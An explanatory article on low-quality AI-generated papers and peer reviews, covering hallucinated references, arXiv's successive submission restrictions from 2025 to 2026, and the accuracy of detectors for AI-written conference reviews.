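# AI slop in scientific publishing, peer review and preprint servers

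## What AI slop in research is, and how it reaches the people who check papers

AI slop is AI-generated work that has little value, took almost no effort to produce and was not properly checked by its author. In research the term covers papers and peer reviews, the reports in which other researchers assess a paper for a journal or conference. Both come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write and edit prose. Work that uses an LLM is not necessarily slop. If a chemist has an LLM correct the English in a finished paper, reads the result line by line and discloses the help, the paper is AI-assisted work, which is allowed on arXiv, the largest public site for papers that have not yet gone through peer review.

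Undisclosed AI writing is harder to classify. An author who doesn't disclose using an LLM may break a venue's rules (arXiv asks authors to report any significant use) but may still have verified every claim. Slop comes from the failure to check, which can happen even when the author discloses the LLM's help. This failure is sometimes visible in the text. CERN Courier (2026), a physics magazine, gives as examples citations of papers that do not exist and comments left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Without such signs, a reader has to judge the paper's substance.

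*Science or Slop?* (2026) uses "slop" somewhat differently, to mean a set of specific defects in a paper. Human-written papers have these defects too, and those with more of them tended to get lower reviewer scores in all nine years of data. AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording whether an AI wrote a text, did worse than chance in most of the same comparisons, so detecting AI writing is a different task from detecting bad papers.

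### Who checks a paper, and when

The author is the first person to check a paper. On arXiv, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the text was produced. A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field then checks whether the submission is scholarly, in scope and in the right category. Moderators can decline a paper, but they do not peer review it or send the author comments.

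After that, or instead of it, the paper goes to a journal or a conference. A journal editor screens the manuscript, invites researchers in the field to review it, and uses their reports to make a decision. In computer science, the big conferences do the same job as journals, with many more people. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 17,886 reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) read the papers and recommended decisions to 1,728 area chairs, senior researchers who each oversaw the reviewing of about 14 papers. Above the area chairs were 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs. The conference expected reviewers to read the whole body of a paper, but not necessarily its appendices.

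Most of the people who check papers are unpaid. ICML gives its best reviewers free registration and recruits many of the others by requiring a reciprocal reviewer to be nominated for each paper. This is an author who reviews other submissions in return for having a paper considered. The requirement ties the number of reviewers to the number of papers, but expertise does not grow at the same rate. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) write in *HalluCitation Matters* that organisers of language-processing conferences have lowered their requirements for reviewers, who often have many papers on unfamiliar topics and little time to read them.

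### Cheap to write, slow to judge

An LLM cuts the time needed to write a paper much more than the time needed to judge it. A reviewer still has to follow the argument, look for flaws in the experiment and know the earlier work well enough to see what is new. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) writes for arXiv that there used to be an "easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that this limit is now up for debate. The rewards have not changed. According to *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026), publishing brings tenure and promotion while reviewing brings almost nothing. When an author submits an extra paper, strangers spend the hours needed to read it.

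Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied LLM use in writing across 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). They identified when each author first posted an abstract with statistical signs of LLM help, then compared that author's output before and after with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The largest increases, up to 89%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English is probably hardest. A fair part of the extra output may therefore be sound work that the language barrier used to delay.

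The comparison doesn't show that adoption makes authors more productive. An author in a productive spell writes more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so adoption would look like the cause of the spell. But the data end before today's far stronger models, so the present effect could well be larger.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects figures from publishers on submissions and peer review. Submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature grew by more than 30%. In one large submission system, review invitations more than doubled over eight years, and the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. This doesn't mean that reviewers' time halved, since editors may be asking a larger pool of people. The problem also predates LLMs. At six ecology and evolution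 journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Achim's own contribution is a mathematical model of why the squeeze could reduce how much science gets verified. In the model, an editor cannot see a paper's quality, only its scope, which is roughly how ambitious it is. Scope used to indicate quality because weak researchers found ambitious work hard to imitate. As papers get easier to produce, the editor has to demand more scope to separate strong work from weak. Bigger papers take longer to verify, and eventually separating the two would take more reviewer time than there is. The editor then has to separate them less strictly, and more scrutiny goes to weaker work. Reviewers volunteer according to how much science their hours establish, so they volunteer less. Past a threshold, verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink.

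In this model, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could observe quality directly. The harm comes from lost information rather than the number of papers, which is why Achim finds that better preliminary screening helps. The model describes a simplified journal, and whether real journals have passed the threshold is an empirical question.

### Surveys and dense prose

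Review articles, also called surveys, cover existing work and report no new results. LLMs are well suited to writing them because they require no experiments and the source material is already text. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, arXiv reported receiving hundreds of them a month in computer science. A good survey compares methods and identifies which findings hold up. The Decoder reported that arXiv described many of the new ones as little more than an "annotated bibliography", a list of papers with a summary of each. Since late 2025 arXiv has restricted such submissions.

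Dense prose is harder to recognise as a warning sign because it used to be a mild sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored preprint abstracts by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, showed the same reversal. An editor who once took polished, complicated English as weak evidence of care now has to discount it. Achim's model depends on the loss of this kind of signal.

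In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 for signs that the literature as a whole had got worse, and mostly found old trends continuing. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore", but the variety of vocabulary showed no significant break and the density of scientific terms kept rising. They conclude that slop has not diluted scientific language. Their findings are good evidence against a general collapse in how papers read, but weaker evidence about quality, since an LLM can supply technical terms as easily as long sentences, and an average over millions of papers would hide a few per cent of bad ones.

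### ICML's growth and its rule on thin slices

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many, according to Kim and colleagues. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, roughly doubled over the same years, from 3,182 to 6,730.

These counts cannot show how much of the growth is slop or how much of it AI caused, because they do not record how the papers were written or how good they are. Machine learning has also grown rapidly as a field, so Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI subfields out of their estimates of output. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* reports that scientific publishing as a whole grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Submissions may also drive their own growth without AI. Achim describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in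 which extra submissions strain reviewers, tired reviewers become less accurate, and less accurate reviewing gives researchers a reason to submit more.

The conference's program chairs blame AI for part of the load. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues criticize "thinly sliced contributions", meaning a large number of papers with small variations on the same theme. Researchers have long been able to split one study into several papers, but the chairs think generative AI has made the practice worse.

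Under the 2026 rule, all of an author's submissions to the conference count as prior work for one another. If two are on related topics, each must cite the other and discuss it in the body of the paper, and the authors must attach an anonymous copy of the related paper. A reviewer who receives one paper therefore learns about the related ones and can ask what it adds. The penalty is desk rejection, in which the organisers turn a paper down without judging its scientific merit. It can apply to the offending papers or to everything the authors submitted.

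The chairs list AI slop as a separate abuse with the same possible penalty, which can extend to all the papers of every co-author, including a group leader who knew nothing of the offence. The slicing rule has a practical advantage over a ban on slop because nobody has to prove that an AI wrote anything.

### Counting references that do not exist

Hallucinated references, which are LLM-invented citations to works that do not exist, are the easiest form of unchecked output to count. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. They searched for each cited title in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used an LLM to exclude references to non-academic sources and fix badly extracted titles, and searched for the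 remaining references in Google Scholar.

Even in papers from before ChatGPT, some references could not be matched, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over that earlier rate. This gives an estimate for the whole literature but cannot show that any particular reference is fabricated.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
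|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932 hallucinated references. Nearly two thirds of the August number were in peer-reviewed papers in PubMed Central, although that figure is based on a 10% sample. Checks catch some of these references. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still got through moderation. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

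The affected papers typically look like real papers whose authors accepted a few suggested references without looking them up. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Those references are unchecked output, but a paper with one invented citation can still contain good research, so the 146,932 figure is not a count of slop papers.

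Sakai and colleagues found a similar pattern using a more laborious method. They ran a title search on 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), then checked every flagged paper by hand. They found at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and in 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers examined only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the same family. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers.

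Sakai and colleagues also warn against treating such a reference as proof that its author used an LLM. Google Scholar had an entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and more than one paper cites it. An author who copies that entry, or imports it with reference software, can cite the nonexistent paper without using an LLM. Zhao and colleagues found the number of such entries increasing in all four of their collections, so search engines are becoming less reliable for checking whether a paper exists.

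## How arXiv has restricted submissions since October 2025

arXiv tightened its controls four times between October 2025 and October 2026. The first change applied to two kinds of computer science paper, the next two applied to first-time authors and to authors who leave unchecked LLM output in their papers, and the last set a monthly limit for everyone. None of these changes forbids AI-assisted writing.

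### Surveys and position papers in computer science

On 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science category stopped taking review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view and report no new results) unless they had already passed peer review. Under arXiv's notice, *Attention Authors*, a journal or conference must accept such a paper before it is submitted to arXiv. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject papers without it.

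arXiv described this as a change of moderation practice. Its list of accepted material, *Policies for specific content types*, covers research articles, theses, conference proceedings, books, lecture notes, translations and comments on other papers. Review articles and position papers were not on that list even before the change, and moderators had let them through at their own discretion. "Is this a policy change? Technically, no!" arXiv wrote in its answers to authors, which a reader quoted on Slashdot, a technology news forum. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, although the summary at the top of the same Slashdot page wrongly had arXiv refusing all unvetted computer science papers.

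The rule relies on journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of time, to judge surveys, and it delays good surveys until those reviewers have finished. arXiv was getting hundreds of computer science surveys a month, compared with 26,000 submissions of all kinds in September 2025, so removing every survey would have cut total submissions by a few per cent at most.

### Endorsement for first-time authors

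Until January 2026, a newcomer with an email address at a university or research institute could submit to arXiv without anyone vouching for them. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, had come to see this as a weakness. He told Singh (2025), an ethnographer of science, that his son had asked an LLM during a hike how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced an abstract, a complete formatted paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. When the son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it generated advice to register with an institutional address. Alumni and hospital staff can also have such addresses, so an address is weak evidence that someone does research.

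Ginsparg also explained why moderators could no longer make up for a weak entrance check. They used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that an author did not know the field. An LLM-written paper can pass this kind of skim because the abstract and even single paragraphs read well, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the argument. He said the surge came mainly from new submitters, while long-time contributors had mostly not changed their habits.

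Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. People who have already posted in that section of arXiv are exempt. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rising number of fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, authors are endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor can therefore qualify without asking anyone for an endorsement.

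The burden falls on people without such connections. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the requirement has an unequal effect on outsiders and proposes a provisional route with internal review. When the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". One letter cannot show how many sound papers the rule keeps out, and arXiv has a reason to apply it uniformly, since someone would have to judge each request for an exception. But an endorser vouches for a person's place in a research community, which is a poor guide to the quality of a particular paper.

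### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors will lose access to arXiv for a year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM generated. After that, 404 Media reported, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model count as evidence. Dietterich reasoned that if authors overlook such errors, nobody can trust the rest of their paper.

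arXiv's leadership has confirmed the one-year ban, but arXiv's public moderation policy, as it stood in November 2026, did not mention it. The policy did state the authors' responsibility, and it already allowed arXiv to make some authors publish in conventional journals first. Dietterich wrote that arXiv had "clarified our penalties", and the text that FlowingData (2026) reproduced bases the ban on arXiv's existing Code of Conduct, which makes each author responsible for the whole paper. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, likewise told CERN Courier in July that arXiv was enforcing old rules.

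Dietterich's announcement gave no end date for the peer-review requirement that follows a suspension. But Sigurðsson said that arXiv imposes the requirement in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

A detection algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can complain about papers already posted. A moderator then has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, according to comments Dietterich made to 404 Media, as relayed by techyes. Authors can appeal. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration, which can find out who posted without clearance.

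Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes the main doubt about the ban, which is whether arXiv can enforce it. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, notes that by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, arXiv will post thousands of papers with hallucinated references every year. Even 3,000 would mean about eight cases a day to document, confirm and perhaps hear on appeal. If arXiv pursues only a few, authors run little risk and have little reason to change.

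Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale. But most arXiv papers with hallucinated references contain only a few, which suggests that a consistently enforced ban would hit many ordinary authors. They would also lose more than a paper mill, which can submit under another name if it can get that name endorsed. A nonexistent reference does not prove LLM use, and is much weaker evidence of it than leftover comments from a model, so a strict reading of "incontrovertible" would spare some of these authors.

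### Two new papers a month

Submissions kept growing after the first three measures. arXiv passed 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026 and received 40,363 that September. Monthly submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, growing about 10% a year. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

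On 1 October arXiv capped everyone at two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out good practice for authors using advanced AI tools and improves its own moderation. Boboris also reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories. This helps explain why arXiv moved from checking authors at entry to limiting how often they submit, since endorsement doesn't stop an established author from suddenly submitting six papers a month.

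闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the details:

- The limit covers all of arXiv, so an author cannot submit two papers in each of several categories.
- A rejected paper uses up one of the two places, because a moderator has spent time on it.
- A paper that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.
- Only the person who submits the paper uses up a place, and co-authors keep theirs.
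- arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines.

The limit of three active submissions dates from 2024. Because authors can submit only two new papers a month, it matters mainly when moderation is slow. An author with two September papers still on hold could submit only one in October. Revisions of papers already on arXiv have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

Submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science, rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐's report on arXiv's announcement. Gault (2026), at 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole. That does not fit the totals, because submissions to arXiv overall only doubled, so sixfold growth must be confined to a fairly small part of arXiv.

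arXiv names three kinds of paper as the problem: thin ones on narrow questions, "salami" papers that divide one study into several, and dense AI-written ones. Papers like these can take almost no time to make. 闻乐 recounts a demonstration by Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who used an AI tool called Prism to write up an experiment that had never taken place. It took 54 seconds.

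### What the growth means for a moderator

Most submissions need little work from a moderator. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, moderators make quick checks, and if a paper looks acceptable, they do nothing further and arXiv posts it. Papers that someone has to examine properly take more work.

If arXiv has 240 moderators and flags 20% of submissions for them, it would have flagged about 4,100 papers in September 2024, or 17 for each moderator. In September 2026 it would have flagged about 8,100, or 34 each, because submissions had roughly doubled.

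The real increase is probably larger. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster than the rejection rate, so the flagged share has not stayed constant. If 30% of submissions were flagged, each moderator would have had about 50 to review in September 2026. The work is also uneven, because a cs.AI moderator cannot easily pass papers to a colleague in astrophysics. However, arXiv may have recruited more volunteers. Scientific American reported in 2022 that about 200 moderators covered roughly 150 categories, each handling up to 30 papers a day, so the system was already stretched before ChatGPT appeared.

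### The case against the cap

Prachee Avasthi, a cell biologist and advocate of preprints, made the fullest case against the cap the day after it took effect. (Claude organised the first draft from Avasthi's notes, as the post discloses.) Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited the science entering the record to what volunteers have time to check. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now go from one result to the next in days. Avasthi argues that this work is legitimate science if people still choose the questions and judge the results, and that the most productive researchers will reach the cap first.

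arXiv's answer is that unlimited submission has a cost too, and other authors pay it. Dietterich said in arXiv's announcement that a "relatively small proportion of authors" submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. The cap is meant to share that time out fairly. This is a reasonable defence of some limit, though it doesn't show that two is the right number, and arXiv has published no criteria for raising it.

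Avasthi uses Dietterich's own statement to argue that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict that group. Moderators used to do roughly this by limiting people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris replies that nobody now knows what rate is plausible. arXiv could instead consider each author's record, for example by allowing fewer submissions from people whose papers it has repeatedly rejected. Its policy already lets it ask particular authors to submit less. But new accounts have no record, and Ginsparg saw most of the 2025 surge in those accounts. A low limit for new accounts and a higher one for authors with a clean history would answer much of Avasthi's objection.

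The harm to early-career researchers depends on how they work. Avasthi mentions a student posting several thesis chapters and a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. For them, the cap usually means waiting a few weeks. This is a nuisance, but it can be serious if a rival posts first or a job application is due. arXiv advises authors to plan ahead. The rule on rejected papers may do more damage, because a student with an unconventional paper could lose half of the month's allowance if a volunteer rejects it, and may decide not to submit it.

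Teams can submit more papers under the cap by taking turns. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to do this, and arXiv tells co-authors to coordinate. This is harmless for a real collaboration, since the number of papers per person stays low. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can rotate submitters in the same way. With ten usable accounts, it could submit 20 papers a month. But each account needs an endorsement and a ban can remove it, so the cap works better with the January and May rules than it would alone. The cap most restricts people who write alone, including careless authors with an LLM and unusually productive ones.

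Avasthi would replace the cap with better screening tools. Authors would submit the records that real work produces, such as raw data, code and logs of what AI tools did, and papers with these records would move through screening quickly. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data and whether the methods support the claims. Some of this looks feasible now, and checking deposited data is a better test than judging prose. But it would suit theoretical papers less well, and the records may get easier to fake, since AI agents that can write a paper can also produce plausible data and code. Sigurðsson replies to calls for better tools that the tools exist, but testing them and building them into a working system takes a lot of effort, and they go out of date quickly as AI changes and authors adapt.

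This dispute is partly about what a preprint server is for. arXiv wants work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Avasthi wants room for a single figure, a failed experiment or a small change of method, and thinks authors should decide when their work is ready. Richardson observes that in computer science and AI, having a paper on arXiv has become an accomplishment in itself. As long as that holds, a more open server will attract more papers written only for the credit, which will be hard to tell apart from small, honest contributions.

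### October 2026

Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the cap has failed, because it limits submissions per person, not the total. About 21,100 people submitting two papers each would reach that figure without breaking any rule.

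It is also unclear how many papers would have arrived without the cap. Submissions grew by about 55% between September 2025 and September 2026. At that rate, October would have brought roughly 41,900 submissions, close to the actual number. October is often busy, and arXiv has announced records for that month in earlier years. The cap might have prevented a larger rise, or it might have had almost no effect because few people were submitting more than two papers.

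A better test would compare submissions per person before and after 1 October, along with rejection rates and the time papers spend on hold. Fewer heavy submitters and shorter delays for everyone else would count as success, even if total submissions kept growing. If the same papers came in under co-authors' names, the cap would have achieved little.

### Other preprint servers

Other servers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Price (2025), in *AI Content is Tainting Preprints*, quotes an August 2025 *Nature* report in which arXiv estimated that it rejected roughly 2% of submissions as products of AI, paper mills or both. bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, turned away more than ten manuscripts a day that seemed formulaic and might have been AI-generated, or a little over 4% of their combined total of about 7,000 submissions a month. The rates are hard to compare because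 the servers counted different things and a moderator's suspicion doesn't prove that AI wrote a manuscript.

SocArXiv, a much smaller server for the social sciences, restricted submissions by topic rather than by number. It paused papers on AI topics, with case-by-case exceptions for empirical social research, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organisation. It also began requiring submitters to provide an ORCID, a persistent identifier for researchers. SocArXiv had no technical means of spotting AI-generated papers, and all its moderators looked at every submission, so a rule based on topic was quick to apply. The rule also excluded careful technical work on AI, which could be posted elsewhere. arXiv cannot exclude AI papers in the same way, because it is the main place to post much of AI research.

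## How AI-written peer reviews are detected, and how many there are

arXiv has to check only papers. Conferences also depend on reviews, and a reviewer who is short of time can upload a submission to an LLM and paste the output into the review form. There are three main ways to look for such reviews: estimate how much of a large body of text came from an LLM, run a detector on each review, or hide instructions in the papers that reviewers receive. Each method measures something different, so the results can differ by a factor of thirty at the same conference.

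### Estimating the LLM share of many reviews

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates α, the share of all the sentences in a conference's reviews that an LLM wrote, without classifying individual reviews. It treats the sentences as a mixture of human and LLM writing and estimates α from their wording.

To do this they needed two sets of reviews of known origin. The human set came from ICLR conferences before ChatGPT. For the AI set, they gave an LLM papers and the conference's reviewing instructions. They then counted how many sentences in each set contained each adjective, because LLMs overuse some of them. ("Meticulous" became almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR review in 2024.) From these counts they calculated two probabilities for any new sentence x: P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if an LLM did. The estimate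 is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which is the one that maximises this sum over all sentences:

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

For example, suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 2% of the new sentences, α is about 10%, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The full method combines the evidence from all adjectives.

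The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth on test mixtures of known composition from three conferences. For the first conferences after ChatGPT's release, Liang and colleagues estimated α at between 6.5% (CoRL, a robotics conference) and 16.9% (EMNLP, on language processing), with 10.6% at ICLR 2024. They found no significant rise in α in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The method returned 1.6% for ICLR reviews written before ChatGPT, so a small part of each figure is probably error.

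Correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT barely changed the estimate of α, but text that ChatGPT expanded from a person's outline into a full review counted almost entirely as LLM text. α therefore measures how much of the wording came from an LLM, and it can be high even if people made all the judgements. It also doesn't identify which reviews contain the LLM text.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the same method to individual texts and counted those with an α above 15%. At ICLR 2025, 26.65% of reviews were above that threshold, almost twice the share a year earlier, but only 3.31% of papers were. The 26.65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 10.6%, which is a share of sentences. Both figures also depend on word counts from particular models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the 2026 paper). The method could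 therefore miss text from a newer model that uses different words, or mistake a person who has picked up the older models' vocabulary for an LLM.

### Pangram's scan of ICLR 2026

A conference needs an AI-text detector to judge a particular review. Pangram sells one, trained on human texts and AI-written counterparts. In November 2025, the company ran it on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Emi found much less AI use in the papers. Several hundred of about 19,000 submissions were fully AI-generated, and 61% were mostly human-written.

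As a control, Emi ran the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited. Pangram has a commercial interest in these numbers, but independent tests described below also found that its detector very rarely mistakes unaided human writing for AI. The 2022 reviews include no human drafts polished with ChatGPT, so the control cannot show how the detector classes such reviews. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that some clearly LLM-written reviews seem to have gone unflagged.

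The day after Pangram's post, ICLR said it would use detectors only to find reviews worth a closer look and would rely on area chairs to identify the bad ones. Reviewers whose reports contained false claims or hallucinated references could have their own papers desk-rejected.

According to ICLR's retrospective the following March, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could consider this when reporting low-quality reviews, much as they would consider a review's being unusually short. Reviewers who are reported repeatedly lose their place in future reviewing. ICLR thus penalised poor reviews, but not those with sound judgements that an LLM had helped write. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations, though not by much if both misclassify the same kind of text.

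Even a small error rate matters with as many reviews as ICLR had, which it counted at 76,139. If humans wrote all of them, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 76. At the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram reports, it would flag about eight.

### Telling polished reviews from generated ones

Many conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish their prose but not to write the review. Saha, Juneja and colleagues assembled 50,156 reviews to test whether detectors can enforce such a rule (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. Of the five detectors they tested, two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, did best.

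| Type of review | Pangram: classed as AI | GPTZero: classed as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human-written, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by an LLM from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by an LLM from a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Pangram classes polished reviews as AI-written too often to justify automatic penalties. If 10,000 reviewers each polished one review within the rules, Pangram would flag about 310 of the reviews. The rate ranged from 0.5% for reviews polished by GPT-5 to 5.5% for those polished by a Qwen model. Saha and colleagues had told the models to preserve the content. When a prompt left out that instruction or included the paper itself, the LLM often added new points, and Pangram classed more of the results as AI.

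Saha and colleagues conclude that Pangram's 21% for ICLR probably overstates the number of fully AI-generated reviews. Careful polishing cannot explain much of this, because a 3% error rate would flag only 3% of reviews even if every reviewer had polished a human draft. A more likely explanation is that reviewers used LLMs to expand their notes. In the experiment, an average of 163 words of main points became a 679-word review, and Pangram nearly always labeled the result "AI" instead of "mixed". Kim and colleagues found that 22.8% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who were allowed limited LLM help said they had used it to expand notes into full text. So 21% may be a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews that an LLM mostly wrote, but it is too high for the share in which no person assessed the paper.

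Some reviewers try to evade detection with a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human. Pangram classed only 44.6% of humanized, fully AI-generated reviews as AI, and another 48.2% as mixed. GPTZero flagged 86.7% of them as AI, but it also flagged 65.6% of humanized reviews that had started as polished human drafts. Using a humanizer could therefore make a reviewer who had followed the rules look more suspect.

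Error rates for reviews do not apply to papers, because Pangram splits a text into short windows and judges each one. A typical review fits in a single window, so one mistake decides the result, whereas a paper has many windows. The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial AI use after the detector flagged a large majority of their windows. Saha and colleagues think polishing alone is unlikely to produce this result if the errors in different windows are independent. The errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. According to NeurIPS, even a score of 100% means only that many parts of a paper show substantive AI use, not that an AI wrote all of it.

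Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built *Sem-Detect* to distinguish human reviews polished by an LLM from fully generated ones by comparing their ideas. Different LLMs tend to make similar points about the same paper, while people make more unusual ones, which remain after polishing. Sem-Detect uses an LLM to break a review into claims, then compares each with the claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper and records the closest match. A classifier combines these similarities with ordinary measures of wording to label the review as human, LLM-refined or fully AI-generated.

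In tests, Sem-Detect correctly labelled 91% of AI-generated reviews. It misclassified 0.66% of human reviews and fewer than 3.5% of refined human reviews as AI-generated. The error rate on refined reviews is about the same as Pangram's on polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' data, so false accusations remain a problem. Sem-Detect found only about two thirds of AI-generated reviews from models absent from its training data.

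Sem-Detect classed 5% of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully AI-generated, while Pangram's detector classed 24% that way. Nobody knows the true labels. If Sem-Detect missed a third of the AI-generated reviews, its 5% would correspond to a true share of about 8%, still far below Pangram's figure. Most of the disagreement is about reviews that combine human and LLM work. Sem-Detect classed 61% of the sample as LLM-refined, but that is probably too high, because in testing it gave the same label to 35% of purely human reviews. Its central assumption, that people make more original points than LLMs, may also become less reliable over time, since a better LLM could make original points and a hurried person often makes obvious ones.

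### ICML's two rules and its watermark

ICML 2026 gave each reviewer one of two rules on using LLMs. The conservative rule banned them at every stage, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative rule, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Of the reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative rule, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and the rest accepted either.

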